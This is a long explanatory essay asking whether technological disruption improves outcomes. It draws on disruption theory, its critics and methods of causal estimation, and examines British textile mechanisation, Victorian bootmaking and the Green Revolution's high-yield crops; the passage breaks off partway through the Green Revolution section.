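# Does disruption bring better outcomes? Evidence from past technological transitions

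## What disruption means and how to tell whether results improved

Disruption occurs when a new technology rapidly overturns an industry's established methods, firms or jobs. An outcome is the end result people want from a field, such as survival in medicine, learning in schools or informed voters in the case of news. An industry can be disrupted without its outcomes improving. If a hospital group replaces all its paper charts with computers within two years, someone still has to measure whether its patients live longer.

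When a new product drives out an old one, buyers must have preferred it and are presumably better off, so people often equate disruption with improvement. This inference works well for shoes and lamps, where the buyer is also the user and can judge the product quickly. It is weaker when one person chooses and another lives with the result, as when a school district buys software for children. It is also weaker when quality takes years to show, or when part of the cost falls on people outside the purchase, which economists call an externality. Scholars dispute what history as a whole shows about whether disruption improves outcomes, but single transitions are easier to examine, and their results have varied widely.

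### Schumpeter and Christensen

The classic statement of the hopeful view of disruption is "Creative Destruction", a chapter in a book that the economist Joseph Schumpeter first published in 1942 (Schumpeter, 1950). He argued that the competition that matters under capitalism comes from new commodities, technologies and types of organisation, which threaten the foundations of existing firms. Small shopkeepers, for example, have much more to fear from department stores, mail-order houses and supermarkets than from another small shop. He called this process "creative destruction" and wrote that such intruders "can only in the rarest of cases fail to improve total output", because the new method is better and also puts pressure on the old firms.

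Schumpeter's claim is about output rather than outcomes, and he qualified it in ways his admirers tend to leave out. He thought one had to judge the process over decades or centuries. He also acknowledged that sudden change can cause pointless losses and "avoidable unemployment", and he saw merit in helping a dying industry shrink gradually instead of collapsing.

Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt turned the idea into a mathematical model in 1992 and shared the 2025 economics prize for it. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (2025) describes the model, a "new and better product" enters the market and the sellers of the older one lose out. Because the model assumes the new product is better, it cannot show whether new products are better in practice. The Academy also stressed conflicts that societies have to manage, and the teaching slides in Nobel Prize Outreach's *Economic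 sciences 2025* (2025) add that it is important to support people who suffer in the process.

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, gave disruption a narrower meaning in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). Disruptive innovations, he wrote, "result in worse product performance, at least in the near term" (quoted in Harvard Magazine's *Clayton Christensen on disruptive innovation*, 2014). *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) sets out the mature theory, which Christensen first drew from the history of computer disk drives.

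Leading firms improve their products on the measure their best customers pay for, such as the storage capacity of a drive. Christensen calls this sustaining innovation, and established firms are usually good at it. In time their products improve beyond what ordinary customers can use, so many buyers are paying for performance they do not need. This "overshoot" leaves a gap at the bottom of the market, which a newcomer fills with a product that is worse on the established measure but smaller, cheaper or more convenient. Its first buyers may be the least demanding existing customers, as with the small steel mills that began with the cheapest grades of steel. Or they may be people who had been buying nothing, as when Sony sold transistor radios to teenagers while RCA was putting transistors into the markets it already served with vacuum tubes.

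Market leaders usually see the newcomer and choose not to respond. Their best customers do not want the product, the margins are thin and the market is small, so middle managers steer money to other projects, sometimes against senior executives' stated wishes. Meanwhile, the newcomer improves and moves up towards richer customers. Christensen's early work did not explain why the leaders then give ground, but Ron Adner and colleagues did so with mathematical models. In these models, market segments overlap more as products improve. A low-price, high-volume firm then profits by invading the established firm's segment, while the established firm profits by retreating to the tier above, until no higher tier is left.

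To win, the newcomer only has to become good enough on the old measure, so the leader may lose its market while its product is still better. Stratechery's *Critiquing Disruption Theory* explains that in the low-end version of disruption, customers may know that the older product has better features and still refuse to pay extra for them. The article argues that this version fails in consumer markets, and that it presumes every attribute that matters can be documented and measured. This assumption is roughly true of a disk drive but much less true of a lesson or a newspaper.

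Christensen used the term "disruptive" narrowly. The World Economic Forum's *What is disruptive innovation?* (2016) reports his view that Uber does not qualify, regardless of its effect on taxi firms, because it started with people who already took taxis. Christensen and colleagues counted 66,773 general-interest articles that used the theory's vocabulary between 1993 and 2016, compared with 133 academic articles in management. They complained that many popular writers applied it to any new technology or start-up that aims to shake up an industry.

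### Does the theory hold up?

In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory on all 77 examples from Christensen's first two books on the subject. They surveyed and interviewed 79 experts on those industries, asking about four conditions. To avoid leading the experts, they did not mention disruptive innovation until the end of each conversation.

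| Condition | Cases that failed it, of 77 |
|---|---|
| Established firms were improving their products | 24 (31%) |
| The improvement overshot what customers needed | 60 (78%) |
| Established firms were able to respond | 30 (39%) |
| Established firms floundered as a result | 29 (38%) |

Only seven cases, or 9%, met all four conditions. Overshoot was the condition met least often. Asked whether surgery had overshot its customers' needs before keyhole methods arrived, one physician replied, "What would such overshoot look like: too little risk of death?" The postal services could hardly have competed with email by launching their own, since their executives controlled neither labour practices nor prices. King and Baatartogtokh thought that simpler causes explained many of the failures, such as pension promises that ruined the old steel companies, or economies of scale that railways made possible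 for a few big meatpackers.

King and Baatartogtokh's scoring favoured the theory, because they counted a condition as met when experts on the same case disagreed. But 79 experts is about one per industry, and this was among the complaints when the magazine printed responses from Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere, Martin Bienenstock and Ezra Zuckerman. Vázquez Sampere added that the theory has more than four elements. Bienenstock, a lawyer, called the 9% figure meaningless, because Christensen never set out to explain every reason a business declines, only to offer a test for spotting which inferior products will go on to take the leader's market. That is a fair reading of the theory's purpose, but it does not explain why so few of the examples, which Christensen had picked himself, fit the theory. King (2017), in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, gives the number of experts as 82 and concludes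 that the seven cases prove disruption does happen, but that it is rare.

Parts of the theory have better evidence. The economist Mitsuru Igami found that newcomers to the disk-drive industry adopted the 3.5-inch format much more quickly than established firms, in a study that *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) summarises. Established firms may have been slower even if they saw the change coming, because selling a new drive could mean losing a sale of an old one. Michael Raynor, Christensen's co-author, classified 48 ventures inside the chipmaker Intel without knowing their fates, and the theory helped to predict which would survive. Students also got better at picking the survivors after a short lesson in the theory. Christensen and colleagues concede that the samples were small and that survival is a coarse measure.

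Jill Lepore, a Harvard historian, made the best-known attack on Christensen's theory in *The New Yorker* in June 2014. She argued that his sources were dubious and that many of his supposed victims were doing fine. Seagate, a disk-drive maker that he had cast as disrupted, had just shipped its two-billionth drive, while most of the newcomers he celebrated no longer existed, according to a passage in Electronic Design's *Lepore challenges 'The Innovator's Dilemma,' Christensen responds*. She also said he had left labour strife out of his account of steel. Crooked Timber's *Lepore on disruption* (2014) highlights her argument that schools, colleges, churches, museums and many hospitals have very different aims from businesses, so even a sound theory of disruption would be the wrong guide to them.

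In a *Bloomberg Businessweek* interview reproduced in news303's *Christensen responds to New Yorker* (2014), Christensen accused Lepore of "a criminal act of dishonesty" and said his later work had dealt with every one of her points. He insisted that disruption "is not a theory about survivability". Macy's was still in business in 2014, but its industry had clearly been disrupted, as the number of traditional department stores in North America had fallen from 316 in 1960 to fewer than ten. U.S. Steel had also survived, but smaller mills had driven it out of everything except high-end sheet.

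He had the stronger argument on the facts of steel and retailing, but I would not say the same about disk drives, which he did not discuss.

The interview shows how much the argument depends on which outcomes people measure. Christensen measured market share and Lepore measured survival, but neither measured what shoppers paid or how long the goods lasted.

The same is true of nearly all the tests of the theory. King and Baatartogtokh asked whether leading firms floundered, Igami studied which firms adopted a new format, and Raynor predicted which ventures would survive. Even if Christensen were right in all 77 cases, an investor could use his theory to identify firms in danger, but a patient or parent could not use it to judge whether the change would benefit them. Christensen himself applied the theory to public services, including a forecast about schools, among other things. Cambridge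 Judge Business School's *Redefining disruptive innovation* lists "pro-innovation bias", the assumption that newer is better, among the continuing controversies over the theory.

### Four questions about any transition

Judging whether quality improved requires measuring outcomes. Sales, speed and the number of users are poor substitutes, because a worse product can do well on all of them if it is cheap enough.

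To tell whether results improved, we need to know who gained and who lost, because an average can rise while a large group does worse. The people who lose their trade are rarely the ones who benefit from the lower prices. The economists Acemoglu and Johnson call the belief that higher productivity automatically raises wages the "productivity bandwagon." Whether wages do rise needs to be checked case by case.

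Whether results improved can depend on how long after the change they are measured. Results often get worse before they get better, in a transition dip, while staff learn the new system and managers rearrange the work around it. Schumpeter's advice to judge over decades is sensible but dangerous, since anyone with a failing technology can ask for another ten years. A decade is also a large part of a working life, so a gain that arrives after thirty years does little for the people the change harmed.

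Did the system become more fragile, meaning more prone to sudden, widespread failure, even if it works better on ordinary days? Replacing a thousand local systems with one shared system may make breakdowns far less frequent, but a breakdown may then affect everyone at once instead of one locality.

### Working out what would have happened anyway

Answering each question requires a comparison with the counterfactual, what would have happened without the technology, which nobody can observe. Schumpeter, writing about what unrestrained competition would have done, admitted to "a very imperfect idea of what might have happened". Researchers have since found ways to estimate the counterfactual, and an invented example shows how these methods work.

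Suppose some schools buy a new mathematics program, and their average score rises from 500 to 520 over two years. The vendor advertises a gain of 20 points. But over the same two years, the average at schools still waiting for the program rises from 490 to 505, perhaps because of a new textbook. Those schools gained 15 points without the program, so the best estimate of its effect is 20 − 15 = 5 points.

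This is a staggered roll-out study: it compares places that a technology reached early with places it reached later, before and after its arrival. It assumes that the early schools would also have gained 15 points without the program. Researchers cannot prove that, but they can check whether the two groups' scores followed similar trends in earlier years. A subtler problem arises once the late schools adopt the program too. They might gain 5 points from it while the early schools gain another 5 because their teachers are getting better at using it. Comparing the two groups would then show no difference, though the program helped both. Careful studies therefore use only places that have not yet adopted the technology as the comparison group.

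A randomised trial removes the worry about which schools choose to buy. Researchers take 100 willing schools and let chance give the program to 50 of them. The two groups will then be alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to record, such as the energy of the head teacher. Luck still matters. If school averages typically differ by about 20 points, the gap between two groups of 50 has a standard error, or typical chance wobble, of

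√(20²/50 + 20²/50) = 4 points.

A measured gain of 5 points would then be compatible with a true effect anywhere from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 13. With 400 schools in each group, the standard error shrinks to 1.4 points and the range to roughly 2 to 8, which is enough to conclude that the program helps. When a small trial finds no effect, it is often too imprecise to rule one out.

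Whether a 5-point gain is large depends on the test, so researchers divide it by the standard deviation, the typical spread of pupils' scores. If the standard deviation is 100 points, the effect size is 0.05 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. An effect size of 0.2 would move the same pupil to about the 58th. Some pupils can also lose ground while the average rises. If the stronger half gained 15 points and the weaker half lost 5, the average gain would still be 5.

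For deaths or cancers, researchers usually compare rates instead. If 4 in 100 patients die after a new operation and 2 in 100 after the old one, the risk has doubled, and it has also risen by two percentage points. Doubling sounds worse, but the percentage-point increase is more informative for a patient, so readers need both figures.

Trials can also mislead. Schools that volunteer may be more enthusiastic than those that adopt the technology later, and most trials end before slow benefits or harms can appear. A trial in 100 schools cannot show what happens when every school in the country buys from the same supplier. Fragility is the hardest problem to detect. If a system collapses on average once in ten years, about nine in ten one-year trials will end without a collapse.

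## Spinning and weaving machines in Britain, 1770–1850

Making cotton cloth takes two main steps. A spinner draws out raw fibre and twists it into yarn. A weaver then stretches lengthwise threads (the warp) on a loom and uses a shuttle to pass a crosswise thread (the weft) through them. In 1770 most British spinners and weavers worked at home. By 1850 nearly all the spinning and most of the weaving had moved into factories. Economists cite this transition both as evidence that machines enrich everyone and as evidence that they impoverish workers.

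### The end of hand spinning

James Hargreaves's spinning jenny let one person spin several threads at once and was small enough to use in a cottage. Richard Arkwright's water frame needed a factory and a water wheel. Samuel Crompton's mule followed around 1780, and manufacturers then added more spindles and later mechanical power. Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) gives the labour needed to spin 100 pounds of cotton at each stage.

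| Date | Method | Hours per 100 pounds |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1700s | By hand | Over 50,000 |
| 1780 | Crompton's mule | 2,000 |
| About 1790 | Mule with 100 spindles | 1,000 |
| About 1795 | Power-assisted mule | 300 |

A person working ten hours a day, 300 days a year, would take nearly seventeen years to work 50,000 hours and about a month to work 300. Cotton manufacture grew from about 1% of the British economy in the early 1780s to 7–8% by 1811–13.

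Women had done most of the hand spinning of cotton, wool and flax. Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, point out that the hand-loom weaver and the coal miner became tragic heroes of British economic history while the hand spinner was forgotten. Ben Schneider, an economic historian at Cambridge, has since tried to measure what the spinners lost in a 2026 article in *Past & Present*, which he summarises in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*.

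Britain had no unemployment statistics in this period, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources, chiefly Arthur Young's accounts of his tours of England around 1770, Frederick Eden's 1797 survey of the poor, and parishes' replies to the commission that investigated the Poor Law, the system of parish relief, in 1834. He estimates that spinning employed about 8% of the British population, or some 700,000 people, around 1770. It was probably the largest source of work outside farming, and women could do it in months when there was no farm work for them.

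Of the 1,563 parishes that replied in 1834, 34% reported little or irregular work for women and 14% reported none. The work was described as seasonal by 19%, including some that also called it scarce. Schneider compared places that appear both in Young's tours and in the 1834 replies. Around 1770, women could find work in all of these places, and it was scarce in only one. More than 40% of the places had spinning. By the 1830s none reported spinning, and half reported little or irregular work for women.

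The new textile factories did not make up for the lost spinning work. In 1851 they employed less than 1% of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Schneider estimates that about 7.5% of the population had to find other work. *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), his earlier working paper, traces the effects from the 1780s to at least the mid-1830s, long enough to span a young spinner's working life.

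Schneider compares the same places at two dates, without a comparison group. Other changes, such as rapid population growth and the loss of winter farm work to threshing machines, could have made women's work scarcer. But several parishes blamed the loss of spinning without being prompted, and spinning work certainly disappeared. Schneider acknowledges that the sources cannot show exactly how many women stayed unemployed.

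His findings contradict an older view. J. L. and Barbara Hammond argued in 1919 that workers stopped resisting spinning machines after the riots of 1779 because the growing trade soon absorbed anyone who lost work, and that weaving took in "any surplus labour from spinning". Acemoglu and Johnson largely accept this account, but the employment figures they give suggest it cannot be true of the whole country. In 1820 the cotton industry employed about 366,000 people, including all factory workers and hand-loom weavers. Even if former spinners and their daughters had filled all of those jobs, cotton would not have replaced nearly half of the 700,000 spinning jobs. The Hammonds may have been right about Lancashire, where much of the new weaving was, but spinners had lived all over Britain.

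### The weavers' good years and the power loom

The spinning mills produced large amounts of cheap yarn, and until the early 1800s only hand-loom weavers could turn it into cloth. Weaving was easy to learn, and a family could do it at home with little equipment. The number of hand-loom weavers in cotton rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806, and their pay rose too. In *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, Allen (2016) finds that weavers earned double or triple what a labourer did in their best years, from the 1790s to about 1814.

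Robert Allen, an economic historian, checked the surviving reports of weavers' pay by working backwards from the price of cloth. Manufacturers supplied the yarn and paid weavers by the piece, so a weaver's weekly income was

(price of a piece − cost of yarn − manufacturer's costs and income) × pieces woven per week.

Printer's cloth, a standard fabric, sold for an average of 279 pence a piece in 1800–14, of which yarn accounted for about 189 pence. Allen calculates that the price would have been 249 pence if weavers had earned only a building labourer's wage. Buyers paid the other 30 pence because weavers were scarce.

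The wage premium that hand weavers earned gave inventors a reason to replace them. Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman who knew nothing about machinery, patented a power loom in the 1780s and spent about £30,000 trying to perfect it, but never produced a profitable one. William Horrocks of Stockport patented the first commercially successful design in 1803. At 35 picks (passes of the shuttle) a minute, his loom was slower than a good hand weaver. The weaver made 100 picks a minute but spent about 35% of the working day setting up and mending broken threads, which reduced the effective rate to 65.

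Allen's figures allow a comparison of a week's weaving by hand and in a mill. Printer's cloth has 84 weft threads to the inch, so a yard takes 84 × 36 = 3,024 picks. Allen assumes that a hand weaver actually worked 47.5 hours a week. Mills ran for 12 to 14 hours a day, and the table is based on an assumed mill week of six 12-hour days.

| | Hand loom | Horrocks's loom | Two of Horrocks's looms |
|---|---|---|---|
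| Effective picks per minute | 65 | 35 | 70 |
| Hours per week | 47.5 | 72 | 72 |
| Yards per week | 61 | 50 | 100 |

A mill worker running one power loom made less cloth than a hand weaver, even when working 50% longer. Thomas Johnson's dressing machine, patented in 1803, stiffened the warp with flour paste before it went onto the loom, which saved the weaver long interruptions. One weaver with an assistant could then run two looms.

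A weaver and an assistant running two power looms made 70 picks a minute, against a hand weaver's 65. Output per hour of the weaver's time was barely higher, and the mill also had to pay the assistant. Most of the mills' advantage came from longer hours and lower pay. Mill owners hired women to run the looms. In 1806 cotton factory workers earned about 10 shillings a week on average, and hand-loom weavers earned 20.

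Allen tested this reasoning by calculating the return on a mill with 100 looms, which cost about £4,500 to build. To return 15% a year over ten years, the mill had to earn about £900 a year above its running costs. Investors at the time expected 10–15%. Using average prices from 1800–14, Allen found that Horrocks's loom could not cover its running costs without the dressing machine. With it, the mill would return 10% at 36 picks a minute and 15% at 38, close to the 35 at which the loom went into use. If weavers had earned only a labourer's wage, cloth would have been cheaper and the loom would have needed about 64 picks a minute to be profitable, a speed that inventors achieved only around 1820. Allen concludes that without the weavers' years of high wages, inventors might never have developed the power loom.

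That is a strong conclusion to draw from a model of one type of cloth, but Ulster provides separate evidence. Its linen manufacturers still used hand weavers in the 1840s, when a man's labour cost about a shilling a day, even though power looms needed only small changes to weave linen and the manufacturers had close ties to Britain. They began to install power looms after the Famine cut the workforce and wages rose.

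Engineers kept improving the looms after mills adopted them. Richard Roberts's improvements of 1822 raised the effective rate to about 76 picks a minute, and it reached 100 by 1836 and 200 by 1860. Estimates of the looms' advantage over hand weaving differ widely. The historian David Landes wrote that by the mid-1820s a boy with two looms could make up to fifteen times as much cloth as a cottage weaver. Allen's speeds imply three to four times as much as a good weaver working full time.

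### The collapse in weavers' pay

Hand-loom weavers' average pay fell from 240 pence a week in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, according to figures from the statistician George Wood that Acemoglu and Johnson use. Adjusted for prices, their pay fell by more than half. Factory workers' money wages barely changed, but rising prices reduced what they could buy by about 10%. Average real pay across the whole cotton industry fell by about half while it was Britain's most inventive large industry.

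A parliamentary committee reported in 1835 that a weaver's weekly income between 1797 and 1804 would have bought 100 pounds of flour, 142 of oatmeal, 826 of potatoes or 55 of meat. The committee's rough index of buying power, the average of these four quantities, fell from 281 pounds to 103 by 1818–25. Near Colne in Lancashire, a family of six earned 52 shillings a week in 1814, 25 in 1819 and 12 in 1833, before paying for loom repairs and rent. Weavers petitioning for help had a reason to exaggerate, but witnesses unsympathetic to them described the same collapse.

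The power loom probably did not cause all of the early decline in hand weavers' pay. Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820. Even if each ran for 72 hours a week at a hand weaver's speed, they would have produced less than a tenth as much as the 240,000 hand-loom weavers. Meanwhile, the number of weavers had grown by 56,000 since 1806, in a trade that almost anyone could enter, and the wartime boom had ended. But by 1833 there were at least 100,000 power looms. Hand weavers' pay kept falling, and was about 75 pence a week in 1830.

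Hand-loom weavers had few other places to work. In 1820 power-loom weaving employed only about 11,000 people, and mill owners preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. Landes thought many weavers stayed in the trade out of stubbornness, because they valued their independence more than better pay in a factory, and he may be partly right. About 240,000 people were still hand-loom weavers in 1831, but the number fell to 40,000 by 1850.

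The new jobs were also worse in ways that wage data do not show. E. P. Thompson's 1963 history of the English working class, which Acemoglu and Johnson use, describes weaving families who worked together, chose their own mealtimes, and lost status if they went into the mill. The mill towns grew faster than their sanitation. In parts of Manchester, 7,095 people shared 33 privies. The death rate in the textile towns rose from the 1820s.

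### Ricardo changes his mind

The economist David Ricardo at first believed in what Acemoglu and Johnson call the productivity bandwagon. In 1817 John Barton wrote to him that machinery could reduce the demand for labour, and Ricardo rejected the argument. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery "did not lessen the demand for labour". In 1821 he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, where he said that his opinion had changed considerably. In a letter the same year he wrote that if machines could do everything that labour did, "there would be no demand for labour".

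Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers changed David Ricardo's mind about machinery. By 1819 he was in Parliament and sat on its committee on the Poor Laws. That August, troops attacked a rally of perhaps 60,000 people in Manchester, where anger among weavers was feeding demands for the vote. The evidence is circumstantial, and other historians see less of a reversal in Ricardo's chapter on machinery. Joel Mokyr and colleagues think he still expected higher productivity to raise saving and, eventually, the demand for workers.

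The weak point in the bandwagon argument is that machines can raise average productivity without raising marginal productivity. Suppose ten hand weavers make 100 yards of cloth a day. An eleventh weaver with a loom would add another 10 yards, so an employer profits from hiring one at any wage below the value of 10 yards. Now suppose machines allow the same ten workers to make 200 yards but leave nothing for an eleventh to do. Average output per worker doubles from 10 yards to 20, but an extra worker would add nothing, so the employer has no reason to raise pay to attract one.

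Wages can still rise with productivity. If the product becomes cheap enough, sales may grow until employers need more people for the jobs machines cannot do, in the same industry or a related one. Spinning machines increased demand for weavers in this way. Acemoglu and Johnson think that new tasks matter more, because they make extra workers valuable again. The railways and heavy industry created many such tasks, but only from the 1830s, and these tasks became widespread only after about 1850.

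Workers also need enough power to claim a share of the gains. Before 1832 fewer than one in ten British men could vote, and the law prevented workers from bargaining collectively, while mill owners could agree not to hire anyone who had quit a neighbouring mill. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, wages started to follow productivity when new kinds of work arrived and workers gained votes and unions. Because these changes came close together, the British case cannot show how much each contributed.

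### Did workers as a whole gain?

Economic historians agree that the weavers lost out, but disagree about whether and when other British workers shared in the gains from industrialisation. Allen's *Engels' pause* (2009) gave the debate its name, after Friedrich Engels's 1845 book on the condition of the English working class. In the figures Allen used, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

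Allen thinks the pause in wage growth was part of how industrialisation worked. New technology increased the demand for capital, such as mills and machines, and capital was scarce, so its owners earned more. The rate of profit rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. He estimates that capital's share of national income rose from about 20% to over 40% during the transition, while labour's fell from about 60% to around half. Capital owners saved and reinvested much of their income. Once there was enough capital to make full use of the new technology, wages began to rise along with productivity.

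Nicholas Crafts disputed this account in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), using newer estimates of national output to argue that there had been little growth to share. Output per worker grew by less than 0.4% a year between 1770 and 1830. By 1820 it was only 16% higher than in 1770, and real wages were 12% higher, so workers had received most of a small gain. Famous inventions had affected only part of the economy. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13% of workers, and steam power added almost nothing to national productivity before 1830.

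Crafts also found that labour's share of national income hardly changed, at 61% in 1770, 56% in 1800 and 59% in 1840. The share going to profits rose, but mostly because the share going to landowners fell. Rents dropped from 22% of national income in 1770 to 8.5% in 1860.

Crafts's result depends on which prices he uses to adjust wages. Suppose a weaver's money wage and the price of bread stay the same while the price of cloth halves. The weaver can buy only a little more than before, because most of the wage goes on food, but the employer now has to sell twice as much cloth to pay it. The wage has doubled relative to the price of what the weaver produces, but has barely risen relative to the prices of what the weaver buys. Crafts calculated labour's share using the prices of what British workers produced, which is the correct method. Living standards, however, should be measured using the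 prices of what workers bought. Measured that way, real wages were 27% higher in 1840 than in 1770, while output per worker was 44% higher. By Crafts's figures, the pause in living standards was therefore smaller than Allen thought, but it still occurred.

Some historians think wages rose much faster. For 1780–1840, Gregory Clark's series shows a rise of about 46%. Humphries and Weisdorf's *Unreal wages* (2019) finds a rise of 35%, using payments to workers hired by the year, which avoids having to guess how many days a labourer worked. Much of the disagreement with Clark is about the price of bread, which he estimated from the price of wheat, while Allen used recorded bread prices. Acemoglu and Johnson side with Allen, persuasively in my view, since the law fixed the standard loaf and the recorded prices were for a product of known quality. Weavers' pay collapses whichever price index is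 used.

Population growth also held wages down. Crafts and Mills (2022), in *Considering the counterfactual*, estimate that before 1760 the English economy could support population growth of about 0.4% a year without a fall in wages, and that afterwards it could support 1.5%. Their simulations suggest that the same surge in population would have been catastrophic for wages in the earlier economy. If they are right, wages that stayed flat after 1770 would have fallen without industrialisation, a benefit that a before-and-after comparison misses.

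The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, made a broader criticism in a 2025 opinion piece, *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*. It argues that the claim that workers waited fifty years for higher wages is at best contested, citing research that shows large material gains after 1820 and a stable labour share between 1820 and 1870. It also attributes some of the pressure on living standards to bad harvests and debt from the Napoleonic Wars. These are reasonable objections to blaming machines for all of the stagnation.

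Its figure for slow productivity growth is Crafts's, which ITIF (2020) had already summarised and credited to him, so it adds no independent support. Many of the piece's paragraphs are about the failings of Marx and Engels, which have no bearing on wages in 1820, and none mention the weavers or spinners. Crafts himself calls the effect of mechanisation on some workers "devastating", which is compatible with his averages. A wage index is also a poor measure of how a household fares when the wife no longer earns anything, which is why Schneider wants unemployment included in any account of living standards.

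### What cheaper cloth was worth

Everyone who bought cotton cloth gained from the machines, but clothing was a small part of what a working family spent. In Allen's cost-of-living index it accounts for 8% of spending, compared with more than 73% for food and drink. Halving the price of all clothing would have raised a family's real income by about 4%, or about 6% using Clark's higher figure of 12% for clothing. The real-wage figures already include these savings. Across all households the gains added up to a large sum, but they were little help to a weaver whose pay had halved.

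A large part of the benefit went abroad. By 1814–16 cotton goods made up 42% of British exports by value, up from 6% thirty years earlier. Between 1801 and 1840, the price of Britain's exports relative to its imports fell by over 40%, so British goods became cheaper for foreign customers.

The transition also harmed people outside Britain. The mills depended increasingly on American cotton, and the American crop grew from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million in 1821. Enslaved people grew much of it, and planters forced many of them to move across the Deep South as cultivation spread. Acemoglu and Johnson note that several standard histories of the cotton industry leave this out.

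### The bootmakers

English bootmaking went through a similar change later in the century, with much less harm to the people already in the trade. Bootmakers cut, stitched and finished boots by hand until the late 1850s, when manufacturers adapted the sewing machine to heavy leather. According to Platypus Economics, an economics newsletter, workers with the new technology could produce more than four times as much as before. Boots became cheaper, so people bought more of them. The industry employed about 220,000 people in 1851 and 213,000 in 1911.

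For her doctoral thesis, *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2024), the economic historian Hillary Vipond used 180 million census entries from 1851 to 1911 and sorted workers by the tasks they did. She found that 152,000 craft jobs disappeared and 144,000 new ones appeared. She also followed individuals from one census to the next and found that few working bootmakers, and especially few of the men, lost their place in the trade. Instead, young men stopped entering it.

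The change still had drawbacks. Craft jobs disappeared in every English county, but the new jobs were mainly in Leicestershire and Northamptonshire, so young people elsewhere had to move or find another trade.

Vipond thinks speed made the difference. When firms adopt a machine slowly, enough demand for the old skill remains for older workers to live on until they retire. I doubt speed is the whole explanation, because the power loom also spread slowly, over more than forty years. Bootmaking was also creating new jobs almost as fast as it destroyed old ones, and workers had far more alternatives in the wider economy after 1850 than in Lancashire in 1820. Job counts can miss losses of pay, too. There were as many hand-loom weavers in 1831 as in 1820, even though their earnings were falling.

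## High-yield wheat and rice, from the 1960s

In the mid-1960s farmers in Asia and Latin America began to plant new varieties of wheat and rice that yielded far more grain per hectare. People call this change, together with the fertiliser and irrigation that went with it, the Green Revolution. By 1970, five years after its release in India, the new wheat covered nearly 10 million hectares in Bangladesh, India, Nepal and Pakistan, and by 1977–78 it covered about two-thirds of those countries' wheat land. Indian wheat yields rose from 0.86 tonnes per hectare in 1960 to 2.79 in 2000.

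Poor families spend most of their money on food, so cheaper grain can help them far more than cheaper cloth helped British workers.

### How a shorter plant yields more

Cereals need nitrogen, but traditional tall varieties can use only a limited amount. When heavily fertilised, their heads of grain grow too heavy for their long, thin stalks, which fall over, a problem known as lodging. Farmers growing tall wheat therefore gained little from buying more fertiliser.

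A short, stiff stalk holds up the heavier head. *Developmental Pathways Are Blueprints for Designing Successful Crops* explains that the shorter plant also puts less of its growth into stem and more into grain. If two plants each weigh 100 grams, and the tall one turns 30 grams into grain while the short one turns 45, the farmer gets 50% more grain from the same weight of plant.

The shortness comes from small genetic changes affecting gibberellin, a hormone that makes stems lengthen. IR8, the first of the famous new rice varieties, lacks 383 letters of DNA in a gene needed to make the hormone, according to *Both semi-dwarf and photoperiod-insensitive traits in rice were important* (Wu, Tseng and colleagues, 2026). Breeders created IR8 by crossing a short Taiwanese variety with a tall Indonesian one. Wheat breeders took their dwarfing genes from a Japanese variety, Norin 10. Wheat with these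 genes still makes gibberellin, but its stems respond to it less.

Many older rice varieties flower only when days are a particular length, which ties them to one season. IR8 has no such requirement, so a farmer with enough water could harvest it and plant a second crop in the same year. Wu and colleagues think both this trait and the short stem mattered.

These varieties are very sensitive to the timing of irrigation, according to Sheetal Sekhri, an economist at the University of Virginia, in *Agricultural productivity and chronic disease* (American Economic Association, 2024). A farmer with a well can water the field on the day it needs it, but one who relies on rain has to wait. The new seed was therefore worth most to farmers who had water and could pay for fertiliser.

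### Yields and incomes

In *Two Blades of Grass*, Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021) estimated the effect on yields by comparing crops whose first high-yield varieties came out in different years. International research centres released their first high-yield wheat in 1965, rice and maize in 1966, barley in 1979, cassava in 1984 and yams in 1990. Using data from 90 developing countries, they tested whether each crop's yield rose relative to those of other crops after its first new variety came out. Comparing crops within the same country and year removes the effect of anything that helped all farmers there, such as good rain or better roads. Nine minor crops that breeders had neglected, including quinoa and buckwheat, served as comparisons throughout.

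Before high-yield varieties of a crop were released, its yield followed the same trend as those of other crops. Ten years after the release, it was 9% higher than it would otherwise have been, and after forty years, 75% higher. The gains built up slowly because farmers switched gradually and breeders kept improving the seed. Cereal yields gained about 1.3% a year, root crops 0.9%, and beans and other pulses 0.7%.

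A country's potential gain therefore depended on what it grew in the early 1960s. At those average rates, a country growing only wheat would have raised its yields by about 80% after 45 years of gains by 2010, while one growing only cassava would have raised them by about 26% after 26 years at the lower rate. Using each country's actual mix of crops, Gollin and colleagues estimated an average gain of 44%.

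Gollin and colleagues then tested whether the countries with more to gain grew richer. Before 1965, countries that specialised in wheat, rice and maize had grown at about the same pace as others, but roughly ten years later they began to pull ahead. The researchers estimate that delaying the Green Revolution by ten years would have left income per head in the developing world 17% lower in 2010. The loss would have been $1,273 a person, or $392 in today's poorest countries. They estimate that income would have been about half as high if the Green Revolution had never happened, but warn that this assumes nothing else would have taken its place.

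The income estimate is less certain than the one for yields. It implies that a 10% rise in yields from new seed, in a country where half the workers farm, raises income per head by about 14%. Farming alone could not raise income that much, and Gollin and colleagues attribute the rest to workers leaving the land for more productive jobs and to falling birth rates, which left more working-age adults per child.

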